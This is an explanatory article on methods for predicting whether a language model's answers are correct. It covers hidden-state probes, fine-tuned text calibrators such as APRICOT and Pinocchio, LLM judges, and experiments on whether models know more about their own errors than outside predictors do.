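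Responses vary in length, so Gnosis first compresses its input to a fixed size. It reduces the sequence of hidden states to, for example, 192 positions, and each attention map to a 256 × 256 grid. Separate small networks summarize the hidden states and the maps, and a final network combines the summaries into a probability that the answer is correct. Because the input has a fixed size, scoring took about 25 milliseconds whether the limit on response length was 12,000 or 24,000 tokens.

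Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate copy of Gnosis for each target model, using two responses to each of about 14,000 mathematics problems and one to each of 40,000 trivia questions. Software graded the responses by comparing their final answers with reference answers. For the largest target model, gpt-oss-20B, generating the data and training took about 12 hours on two processors and cost about $25.

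On Qwen3 1.7B, Gnosis outperformed a learned probe that reads only the hidden state at the final answer token. Its AUROC was 0.95 against the probe's 0.86 on mathematics, 0.87 against 0.71 on trivia, and 0.80 against 0.69 on a broad academic exam. This suggests that the rest of the response holds useful evidence, but the comparison covers only one target model and omits the position just before the answer, which worked best for Xi and colleagues. Adding attention maps to the hidden states helped Gnosis little on trivia and more on mathematics.

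Gnosis also came close to its full performance after seeing 40% of a response, though it was trained only on complete ones. A deployer could use this to stop failing attempts early. But the test pooled different problems, and Bulut's results suggest that signals early in a response mostly reflect how hard the problem is. If so, stopping early would save computation on hard problems, but the early signal wouldn't predict whether a second attempt at the same problem is likely to go better.

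### Earlier designs

Training a predictor on a model's internals goes back at least to the BlenderBot study. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues did this at a larger scale, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. They added an output, called a head, that estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, at the last token of the question. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the head learned to predict expected accuracy rather than whether one particular answer was right. Modern probes leave the target model unchanged, but Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model along with the head. This could create useful information in the hidden states as well as teach the head to use what was already there.

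They then tested the head on other tasks. The table gives AUROC and then the Brier score for the 52-billion-parameter model. The second column is for a head trained only on trivia, and the third is for a head trained on the first four tasks listed.

| Test task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
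| Last word of a passage | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

The head trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities for them were poor, with a Brier score more than four times that of the head trained on all four tasks. On the last-word task, the trivia-trained head gave low scores to nearly everything. Training on more tasks helped even with word problems, which neither head had seen in training.

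The score also changed with information in the prompt. The model's P(IK) was 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained the head only on questions without added context.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using the hidden states of OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. The network had three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers of the target model, from the 16th to the 32nd, and trained the network on five topics at a time before testing it on a sixth. The statements came from a prepared dataset, so the network learned to judge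 whether a sentence was true, not whether the model's own answers were correct. Xi and colleagues note that Servedio and colleagues later found that hidden states only weakly identified the correct response among a model's own samples.

Azaria and Mitchell trained only on affirmative statements. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) describe later work in which a linear classifier trained only on such statements failed on negated ones, while one trained on both kinds generalized to new topics. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trained Azaria and Mitchell's network on true and false statements, tested it on altered versions of them, and concluded that representations of truthfulness "rely on superficial resemblance". *LUMOS* (2026) adapts Azaria and Mitchell's design to multiple choice by scoring the question joined to each option and choosing the highest-scoring option.

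Semantic entropy probes, introduced by Kossen and colleagues in 2024, predict agreement among sampled answers instead of correctness. To compute semantic entropy, software samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. If seven of ten answers name Amy Williams and three name Michael Phelps, the entropy is 0.61. If all ten name Phelps, it is zero even if Phelps is wrong, so semantic entropy, like other measures of agreement, misses consistent mistakes. The probe estimates semantic entropy from hidden states, which, as Xi and colleagues note, reduces the computation spent on sampling. Training it requires no graded answers, but a deployer would need some to convert its output into a probability that an answer is correct.

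### Difficulty, length and format

Kadavath and colleagues' caution about general difficulty applies to any probe. A probe may also have learned that hard questions tend to be longer or have a different format. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the highest scores for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, whose birth years most models would know. This result is consistent with a probe that measures either the model's knowledge or how famous a person is.

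Di Cicco tested whether the code probe was relying on prompt length. A classifier given only the number of tokens in the prompt had an AUROC of 0.657, and more flexible classifiers did no better with the same input. To remove the effect of length from the hidden states, Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting each of their 2,560 numbers from prompt length, subtracted the predictions, and trained the probe on what remained. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.881 to 0.842, so length explains little of the result.

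Task difficulty could still explain much of the probe's performance. The benchmark sorts its tasks into easy, medium and hard, and Di Cicco did not test how well these labels alone predict success. If the three groups were equally large and the model passed 80% of easy tasks, 30% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones, its overall pass rate would be 40%, as observed. A predictor that used only the labels would then have an AUROC of 0.82, nearly as high as the probe's. The real pass rates may be less spread out, which would make the labels less predictive.

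A broader control gives a classifier the text of the question without the target model's hidden states. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a separate OpenAI model to turn each question into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and trained assessors on these vectors with the same grades. On trivia, an assessor using logistic regression beat the probe for five of the six target models. One using decision trees beat it for all six, with AUROCs from 0.834 to 0.898. A good result on familiar questions is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found information available only inside the model.

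If text-based assessors do better than the probe, that doesn't show that the hidden states hold less information than the text, because the assessors used more flexible classifiers than the probe's difference of means. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues base their argument on results from new factual subjects, where the probe usually did better than the assessors.

Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate a model's own knowledge from general question difficulty by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training data. They trained a P(IK) head for each model and looked at the trivia questions that only one model got right, 650 for A and 826 for B. Each head gave a higher average score to the questions that only its own model got right. A's head averaged 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right, while B's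 head averaged 0.409 and 0.477 on the same two groups. If both heads had learned only general difficulty, they should have agreed on which group was easier.

Each head therefore learned something specific to its own model, though the differences are only about six percentage points. This doesn't show that the information had to come from hidden states. If A's training data covered some topics better than B's, a text calibrator trained on A's graded answers could learn which topics those were. Kadavath and colleagues also trained each model to predict the other's successes, with mixed results.

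## How does a separate model predict correctness from text?

A text calibrator needs no hidden states, so even a customer of a closed commercial model can build one from graded answers.

### Predicting from the question alone

An assessor learns from the same kind of grades as a probe, but its input usually comes from the text of the question instead of from hidden states. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* describes a version that needs little compute, which averages the GloVe vectors of the words in the question. GloVe gives every word a fixed vector based on which other words tend to appear near it. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then predicts success from the average. Another version uses more compute to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on the text of the question.

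Averaging word vectors discards word order, so the random forest receives the same input for "Did Brazil beat Germany?" and "Did Germany beat Brazil?" Embeddings from a language model keep more of the meaning. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) compared OpenAI's embeddings with older word vectors and with counts of short word sequences, and found that OpenAI's embeddings gave better predictions on questions similar to those in training.

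*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that scores pairs of a language model and an assessor, and it doesn't let the assessor read the model's output. This saves the computation of generating answers that will predictably fail, and it prevents the target model from raising its score by writing more persuasively. The assessor may use the model's hidden states for the question, so a probe at the end of the question would qualify.

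They score each model and its assessor as a pair because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable, so its assessor would come first if assessors were ranked alone. Their main measure is coverage at a chosen limit on risk, such as 5%. In their example, a model that is right half the time beats one that is right 66% of the time because its assessor predicts its failures much better.

### APRICOT and its clusters

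APRICOT, an early text calibrator for modern language models, takes both the question and the answer as input. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues designed it for models that return only text (*Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, 2024). They thought a single grade was a poor training target because an answer with a 70% chance of being right still gets a grade of 0 or 1 rather than 0.7.

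Their solution was to borrow grades from similar questions. They embedded all the training questions and ran a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN, which groups nearby points without being told how many groups to find. They then computed the target model's accuracy in each cluster and trained DeBERTaV3, a small language model that reads text but doesn't generate it, to predict that accuracy. For question *i* in cluster *C*, the loss is:

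loss = (*p_i* − *a_C*)², where *a_C* = (1/|*C*|) Σ *y_j* over all questions *j* in *C*

Here *p_i* is the calibrator's estimate, |*C*| is the number of questions in the cluster, and *y_j* is 1 if the target model got question *j* right and 0 otherwise. One cluster held three questions about the number of fluid ounces in an imperial pint, a half pint and a quarter pint. If the target model got two of them right, the training target for all three would be 0.67, including the one it got wrong.

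Questions on similar topics may not be equally difficult. Another cluster grouped the computers in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Blake's Seven* with IBM's chess machine and an Apple handheld. Most clusters were also very small, often with only three questions, so many of the targets for Vicuna v1.5 7B, a small open model, were 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

Ulmer and colleagues tested APRICOT on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, using trivia questions and questions about a passage of text. The table gives AUROC. The last row is for a version they trained on individual grades instead of cluster accuracies.

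| Source of the score | Vicuna, trivia | Vicuna, passages | GPT-3.5, trivia | GPT-3.5, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| APRICOT, question only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| APRICOT, question and answer | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Question and answer, individual grades | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Letting the calibrator read the model's answer helped in three of the four cases, probably because the clusters were small. All questions in a cluster share the same target, but in a cluster of three, an answer's own grade makes up a third of that target, so the calibrator can still learn what a wrong answer looks like. Adding the model's step-by-step reasoning to the input never raised AUROC and usually lowered it.

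Cluster targets appear to help calibration more than ranking. ECE was 0.02 to 0.09 with cluster targets and 0.13 to 0.16 with individual grades. But the version with individual grades was at a disadvantage, because Ulmer and colleagues weighted its training loss as if right and wrong answers were equally common, which distorts the probabilities. GPT-3.5 got 85% of the trivia questions right, and with those weights, the score that minimizes the loss for an answer with an 85% chance of being right is 0.5. Later text calibrators train on individual grades without such weights and can be well calibrated.

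Some kinds of stated confidence have even lower ECEs in their results, but not all of these ECEs are believable. Vicuna's verbal labels on the passage questions have an ECE of 0.00 but a Brier score of 0.45, and a calibrated score can't have a Brier score much above 0.25.

### One token and two logits

Newer text calibrators are themselves language models. Researchers fine-tune them on thousands of graded answers, then ask them whether an answer is correct, much as in P(True).

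A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Hayes and colleagues let the calibrator choose between "i" for incorrect and "ii" for correct, and apply a softmax to those two logits alone:

P(correct) = e^(*z_ii*) / (e^(*z_i*) + e^(*z_ii*)) = sigmoid(*z_ii* − *z_i*)

If the logit for "ii" is 2.0 and the logit for "i" is 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. A logistic-regression probe uses the same function, but fine-tuning also changes how the model processes the text. Xiao and colleagues use the probability of "yes" instead, which should make little difference once the calibrator has been trained to answer only "yes" or "no".

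Training uses the cross-entropy loss on this one token, which is −ln *p* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *p*) for a wrong one. Like the Brier score, this loss is smallest on average when *p* equals the true chance of being right. A calibrator can therefore learn probabilities from individual grades, provided it sees many similar answers. Both groups used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to its layers. In Pinocchio, these matrices contain less than 1% of the parameters.

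Training details can still make the probabilities poorly calibrated. Xiao and colleagues varied the batch size, the number of examples the calibrator processes before each update to its weights. For a calibrator of Qwen2.5 7B's answers, ECE was 0.146 with a batch of one, 0.025 with a batch of 16 and 0.102 with a batch of 128. The batch of one also gave the most accurate yes-or-no predictions, so choosing the batch size by accuracy alone would have produced the worst-calibrated probabilities.

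The calibrator's performance also depends on how its prediction is read out. On a validation set, Hayes and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.859 from the two logits, but only 0.749 when they had the trained calibrator write its probability as a number. A small neural network reading the calibrator's own hidden states reached 0.878. This last method works even if the target model is closed, because it requires access only to the calibrator.

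### One calibrator for eight models

Xiao and colleagues (ICML 2026) asked whether a calibrator benefits from seeing more than one model's mistakes. They posed the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, to eight open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote free-text answers averaging 198 tokens, which a language model with access to the correct answers graded.

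They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B into a Specific Correctness Model, using about 10,000 graded responses from one target model, and a Generalized Correctness Model, using all eight sets of responses together. The generalized model's prompt includes the name of the model that answered, so it can learn that one model is weak at law and another at chemistry. All eight sets use the same questions, and none of the test questions appear in the training data.

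On the MMLU test questions, the generalized version had a higher AUROC for all eight target models, averaging 0.866 against 0.825. The gains ranged from 0.030 for Qwen2.5 7B to 0.064 for Qwen2.5 72B. Average ECE was about the same, at 0.024 against 0.026. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with trivia questions, the average AUROCs were 0.901 and 0.869. In a third test, where models turned a question into a database query, the generalized version also did better for both target models they report.

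For strong target models, a calibrator's yes-or-no predictions may be useful only with the gain from using a generalized calibrator instead of a specific one. Gemma3 27B gets 78.8% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting "right" is 78.8% accurate. The specific calibrator was 79.6% accurate, and the generalized one was 83.6% accurate.

Part of the advantage comes from extra training. The generalized calibrator was trained on eight times as many responses as any specific one, with eight times as many passes over each question. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds until more training stopped helping, the gap in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B narrowed from 0.033 to 0.018. More graded answers from the target model might narrow it further, but a deployer who has no more of them can apparently get some of the same benefit from another model's graded answers.

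### Question type, knowledge and phrasing

Xiao and colleagues trained versions of these calibrators with less input to see what they learn from. One reads only the question, which makes it an assessor. Another also reads the letter of the option the target model chose, and the full version reads the whole response. The table gives AUROC for predicting Llama 3.1 8B's correctness on MMLU.

| Input | Trained on Llama 3.1 8B | Trained on eight models |
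|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

A calibrator that receives only the question can identify its type and estimate how often models fail on that type. Adding the letter of the target model's answer lets the calibrator use its own knowledge of the subject. For example, if it can answer a chemistry question correctly, it can detect that the target model chose the wrong option. The full response adds how the target model phrased and explained its choice. For the calibrator trained on eight models, AUROC is 0.281 above chance with the question alone and 0.390 above chance with all the input.

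"Phrasing" is too narrow a term for the last step. Responses to mathematics questions often include more than 1,000 tokens of working, so the calibrator may be detecting the argument's errors as well as its tone.

The model's name adds little. Removing it during training lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847 for the eight-model calibrator that reads the answer letter, although yes-or-no accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points. Most of what this calibrator learned on MMLU therefore applies to language models in general.

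### Pinocchio

Pinocchio extends this design to closed models and to questions with images. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads text and images, on 32,419 graded responses from seven models. Four were among the strongest models of mid-2026: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3. The others were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B.

Strong models make few mistakes on familiar tests, which leaves a calibrator with few wrong answers to learn from. Hayes and colleagues therefore looked for benchmarks that strong models get right between 20% and 80% of the time, and chose twenty. Eleven of them include images, on which these models still fail often. Adding the image questions to 1,000 text examples raised AUROC on text benchmarks from 0.730 to 0.789, though the gain was smaller with 2,500 text examples.

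On the main test, Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.863. The best alternative that needs only one pass and works on every question, a combination of stated confidence and response length, reached 0.649. TypeSafe Jev, a commercial model sold for making decisions with probabilities attached, reached 0.666 on the text questions, compared with Pinocchio's 0.868 on the same answers, but Jev was not trained on these models' graded answers. The main test's breakdown by target model covers only GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, for which Pinocchio's AUROC ranged from 0.835 to 0.886. On held-out answers from the four strongest models, it was between 0.852 and 0.862.

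Pinocchio's ECE of 0.107 is about four times the Generalized Correctness Model's average on MMLU. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but Pinocchio was also trained with three times as many passes over its data and ten times the learning rate, both of which can make a classifier overconfident.

Pinocchio's size hardly affected its performance. Versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.857, 0.863 and 0.859, and a text-only version with 0.8 billion parameters reached 0.861 on text responses. Xiao and colleagues found that size clearly mattered on MMLU, where Gemma calibrators with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters predicted Gemma3 12B's correctness with 77%, 80% and 83% accuracy. The results may differ because larger calibrators can answer more exam questions themselves, while none of Pinocchio's versions can solve problems that the strongest models get wrong.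 If so, Pinocchio must rely mostly on other signs of error.

### What Pinocchio relies on

Hayes and colleagues changed Pinocchio's input in several ways to find those signs. The table gives the AUROC after each change.

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.863 |
| Question left blank | 0.805 |
| Model name removed | 0.850 |
| Benchmark and model names removed | 0.813 |
| Response cut at 200 characters instead of 800 | 0.790 |
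| Response cut at 3,000 characters | 0.869 |
| Words such as "maybe" and "I think" removed | 0.864 |
| Such words added | 0.857 |

They conclude from the blank-question result that Pinocchio uses the answer and doesn't just estimate how hard the question is. The comparison of answers to the same question supports this, but the 0.805 is weaker evidence than it looks. The prompt still contained the benchmark's name, and a lookup table of benchmark accuracies would reach about 0.75 from that name alone.

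The benchmark's name, which a deployer usually can't supply, seems to matter more than the model's. Removing the model's name worsens the result by 0.013, and removing both names worsens it by 0.050. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models were right about 17% of the time, Pinocchio gave at least half of the right answers a score below 0.2. This would happen if it had learned to give low scores to nearly every answer from that benchmark.

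Adding hedging words to answers barely changed Pinocchio's AUROC, so it does not depend on them to rank answers. But they lowered its average score by 5.6 percentage points. A deployer with a fixed threshold would therefore send more answers to review if a new version of the target model, or a new system prompt, made the model's answers more tentative.

Pinocchio reads only about the first 1,500 characters of the question and the first 800 of the response, or roughly 130 words. Raising the response limit improved benchmark performance by only 0.006, but in a contract review or a long piece of code, the error may lie in text that the calibrator never receives. Pinocchio also can't locate the error in an argument. When Hayes and colleagues used it to score single steps of reasoning, its AUROC was 0.53, close to chance. They trained it only on English text and tasks that can be graded automatically.

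### Verifiers, reward models and judges

Several other kinds of model also read an answer and return a score. A reward model scores responses so that developers can train a language model to produce better ones. Most reward models learn from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, and their scores have no fixed scale. A score of 3 means a response is better than one that scores 2, but neither score is a probability that the response is correct.

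A verifier, also called an outcome reward model, learns from answers graded right or wrong, which makes it very similar to a text calibrator. The main difference is that a calibrator should take into account which model wrote the answer. If a calibrator can't tell whether an answer is right, it should output 0.9 when the answer comes from a model with 90% accuracy on such questions, and 0.4 when the model's accuracy is 40%. Xiao and colleagues point out that a reward model should ignore the source, because a response doesn't deserve a reward for coming from a model that is usually right.

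In practice, the distinction between calibrators and verifiers is less clear. The Generalized Correctness Model and Pinocchio both perform almost as well without the model's name, and a verifier can also learn which types of question models tend to get wrong. Neither paper's main results include a trained verifier as a baseline, so they give no direct evidence that calibrators do better. A deployer who already has a verifier could recalibrate its scores on a sample of graded answers and compare it with a calibrator.

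An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade answers, with no training on the target model's record. Hayes and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini for the probability that each response was correct, without showing it the reference answer. Its AUROC was 0.532, and its Brier score of 0.257 was slightly worse than that of a constant score. GPT-5-mini also graded some of the training data, but with a rubric. Without one, a judge has to know or work out the answer, and GPT-5-mini often couldn't on questions this hard.

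A stronger judge on easier questions does much better. Xiao and colleagues prompted Qwen3-32B to reason about each MMLU response and showed it five graded responses to similar questions. This judge's AUROC was 0.862 for Llama 3.1 8B's responses and 0.796 for Gemma3 27B's. The Generalized Correctness Model, which is a quarter of the judge's size, reached 0.890 and 0.865. The judge was also less well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.103 and 0.119 against 0.023 and 0.029. Prompting a judge with graded examples is still a reasonable choice for a deployer who has graded answers but can't fine-tune a model.

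### Cost compared with repeated sampling

A fine-tuned calibrator is fast because it generates no text. Pinocchio takes about 0.1 seconds per answer on one processor, and the Generalized Correctness Model takes about 0.125 seconds. The Qwen3-32B judge took 2.6 seconds because it reads five examples and writes out its reasoning. At that rate, scoring the 3,511 test questions takes two and a half hours, which Xiao and colleagues say is already more than it takes to train a calibrator for one target model.

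Repeated sampling takes more compute because the target model has to write every extra answer. Hayes and colleagues estimate that Pinocchio takes five to ten times less compute, because sampling methods usually draw five to ten answers. This probably understates the saving, since they count one pass through a small calibrator as equal to one full answer from the target model, which may be many times larger and produces its answer one token at a time.

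Sampling, however, requires no training and needs grades only for recalibration. Collecting Pinocchio's training data took about 32,000 runs of the target models, as many as drawing ten extra answers to each of 3,200 questions, and someone also had to grade the results. With 5,000 graded responses, equivalent to ten extra answers to each of 500 questions, the calibrator reached 96% of its full performance. Training took two to three hours on four processors.

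Sampling could still be cheaper for a product with few users, but on hard questions it may predict correctness too poorly to be worth even the lower cost. Hayes and colleagues drew ten answers per question from two more open models, Granite 4.1 30B and Devstral 2 24B. The best sampling method had AUROCs of 0.588 and 0.553, while Pinocchio scored 0.806 and 0.836 on the same models' answers. In their test of Llama 3.1 8B, one sampling method beat Pinocchio on two benchmarks with short answers. But Llama got only six of 100 questions right on one benchmark and two of 100 on the other, which is too few to show which method is better.

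## Does a model know more about its own errors than an outsider can?

A text calibrator can predict a model's errors without access to its internals, but the hidden states may contain useful information that does not appear in the text. Researchers call this privileged knowledge, and they test for it by building two predictors of the target model's errors, one from the target model and one from another model. Both predictors get the same input and learn from the same graded answers, so if the target model has privileged knowledge, the predictor built from it should do better.

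The comparison is fair only if the two models are about equally capable, because a stronger model may predict errors better simply by knowing more about the subject. A self-probe learns to predict the target model's grades from that model's own hidden states, while an external probe learns to predict the same grades from the hidden states of another model processing the same question.

There is some reason to expect a self-probe to do better than an outside predictor. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on their own behaviour predicted their own choices in hypothetical situations better than other models did, though mainly in simple settings. But predicting a choice is different from predicting whether an answer is right. A model could be certain that it will answer "Chicago" and still have no information about whether Chicago is correct.

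### Models that predict each other's errors

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own correctness and each other's on MMLU. The table gives AUROC, first when the predictor sees only the question and then when it also sees the target model's response.

| Predictor | Qwen's errors, question only | Llama's errors, question only | Qwen's errors, with response | Llama's errors, with response |
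|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

Qwen is the better predictor in every column, including those for Llama's errors. Averaging over both models cancels out this difference. Given only the question, the models average 0.755 on their own errors and 0.743 on each other's. Xiao and colleagues' two comparisons of smaller models show the same pattern, with differences of 0.005 and 0.009. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained their two 12-billion-parameter models on each other's grades, and their figures give a difference of 0.013.

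All four differences favour self-prediction, but they are too small to rule out chance. Xiao and colleagues report two runs in which Qwen2.5 7B predicted its own correctness from the question, with AUROCs of 0.719 and 0.730.

When the predictors also see the response, the models average 0.813 at predicting their own errors and 0.830 at predicting each other's. This is mostly because Qwen predicts Llama's errors much better than Llama does. Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%, so Qwen can more often identify a wrong answer because it can produce the right one.

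Fine-tuning might have hidden an advantage models have in predicting their own errors, so Xiao and colleagues also tested five small models without fine-tuning. Averaged over all pairs, AUROC was 0.685 when a model predicted its own errors and 0.694 when it predicted another model's. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five target models.

### Question-side shortcuts

Part of a predictor's score can come from the question alone. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe several ways this happens. A guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never on an open one, so recognizing the type of question helps predict whether the answer is correct. Recognizing the subject also helps. Incomplete answer keys create another shortcut. If a dataset lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's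 field, "mathematics" counts as wrong, and a probe can learn that answers to questions of this form are often marked wrong.

To measure the total effect, Seo and colleagues used sBERT, a text-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many facts. They trained a classifier on the questions' sBERT vectors to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly, and called the classifier's score the Approximate Question-side Effect. They subtracted this score from that of a probe on Llama's own hidden states and treated the remainder as Llama's awareness of its own knowledge.

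On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the sBERT classifier had an AUROC of 0.826 and the probe had 0.888, so only 0.062 could be attributed to the hidden states. Seo and colleagues then regrouped the questions so that the training and test sets shared no subjects. The classifier's AUROC fell to 0.576 and the probe's to 0.703, while the difference rose to 0.128. After similar clean-ups of four datasets, the difference ranged from 0.067 to 0.178.

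These remainders probably overstate privileged knowledge. sBERT can identify a history question but has little information about which historical figures are obscure. A larger outside model would have that information, yet the subtraction counts it as Llama's self-awareness. The subtraction also treats AUROCs as additive, which they aren't. The method shows that much of a probe's score comes from the question, but a probe on an outside model of similar size is a better test of whether the rest is privileged knowledge.

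### Errors that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject of a question, rather than whether its answer is true. A model with no information about an obscure person, such as Brenda Johnston in their example, may guess that she was born in Portland. The same model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together in its training data. Because the second error draws on this learned association, its hidden states resemble those of successful recall.

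They collected 12,293 factual prompts and sorted each wrong answer by how much it depended on the subject's name. To measure this, they blocked the model's attention to the name's tokens and recorded how much the next-token probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B made 8,787 errors, of which 1,406 (16%) were associated.

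Existing detection methods separated unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but the range for associated errors was only 0.48 to 0.69. A single overall AUROC hides this weakness. With Llama's mix of errors, a probe that scored 0.90 on unassociated errors and 0.60 on associated ones would score 0.85 overall. Training the model to refuse didn't solve the problem either, since the trained model refused 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones.

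Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because their definition selects errors that depend on the subject even more than a typical correct answer does. But when Cheang and colleagues also corrupted the hidden states directly, at the subject's name and at the last token, associated errors again responded much as correct answers did.

An outsider may do better than the model on associated errors. A text calibrator that has learned that Obama was born in Honolulu can reject "Chicago", but only if it sees the answer. Outsiders can also predict many unassociated errors, because these are most common for obscure subjects. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors, compared with 34% for the subjects with the most. The target model's hidden states should be most useful for moderately well-known subjects, where models differ in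 which facts they have learned.

### How agreement hides private information

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran the most direct test of privileged knowledge so far. For each of three target models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B), they trained a self-probe on the model's own hidden state at the end of the question. They also trained external probes on the hidden states of the other two models and an embedding model of similar size, read at the same point. The questions came from factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K).

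On the full test sets, the self-probe had no advantage over the best external probe in mathematics, and on factual questions it had an advantage only for Gemma. But Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best for predicting the other models' errors, so its advantage may come from representing questions better rather than from knowing more about its own errors.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that these results were hiding something, because any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. An external probe can therefore do well by detecting whether its own model will succeed. A small example shows how this works. Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions:

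| | A right | A wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B right | 40 | 10 |
| B wrong | 10 | 40 |

A's hidden states contain a signal that is on for 80% of the questions A gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong, regardless of whether B is right. A self-probe on A therefore predicts A's correctness with an AUROC of 0.80. B's hidden states show perfectly whether B will be right, but contain no other information about A. Because B is right on 40 of the 50 questions A gets right and 10 of the 50 it gets wrong, the external probe also scores 0.80. A researcher who saw only these two scores would conclude that A has no privileged knowledge.

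On the 20 questions where exactly one model is right, the self-probe still scores 0.80. The external probe scores 0, because B is right on exactly the questions A gets wrong.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore compared the probes on these disagreement subsets but still trained them on all the questions. If they had trained on disagreements alone, an external probe could have learned to predict the opposite of its own model's success, which would have been as informative as predicting the target model's success.

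On factual questions, the self-probe now beat the best external probe for all three models on all three datasets, but it still had no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliable somewhere around layers 10 to 15, and grew with depth. This pattern fits an explanation based on memory, since models learn different facts from their training data, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem than on the model.

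### How large the advantage is

Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%, meaning that the self-probe closes about 5% of the gap between the external probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. For example, if the external probe has an AUROC of 0.50 and the self-probe has 0.53, the self-probe closes 0.03 of the 0.50 gap, or 6%.

In a follow-up that added the larger Qwen3-32B as an external model, the self-probes' advantage on factual questions was 0.015 to 0.034 averaged over layers and 0.030 to 0.081 at the best layer. Seven of the nine layer-averaged differences were statistically significant. The reported figures also imply that the self-probes' layer-averaged AUROCs on these disputed questions were only about 0.50 to 0.57, so even a probe with access to the target model's hidden states can barely predict which of them the model will get right.

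A self-probe's win on the disagreement test shows that at least one of the two models has private information, but not which one. If model A in the example had no private signal, its self-probe would score 0.50 on the disputed questions and still beat the external probe's 0, because B's signal misleads the external probe there. Self-probes won in every pairing of the three models, which suggests that at least two of them have private information. The size of a win doesn't measure how much private information the target model has.

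The full test set is usually more relevant to a deployer, because nobody knows in advance which questions two models will disagree on. The table shows the self-probe's AUROC minus the best external probe's, each at its best layer, with Qwen3-32B included.

| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.011 | +0.031 | +0.024 | −0.004 | −0.028 |
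| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.011 | −0.007 | −0.012 | −0.010 | −0.009 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.009 | −0.005 | 0.000 | +0.004 | −0.029 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.005 | +0.001 | −0.003 | −0.016 | −0.018 |

The external probe did better in 13 of the 20 cases. At worst, it scored 0.031 lower, which means it ranked about three more right–wrong pairs in every hundred in the wrong order. These figures slightly overstate how well external probes do, because each one uses the best-performing external model.

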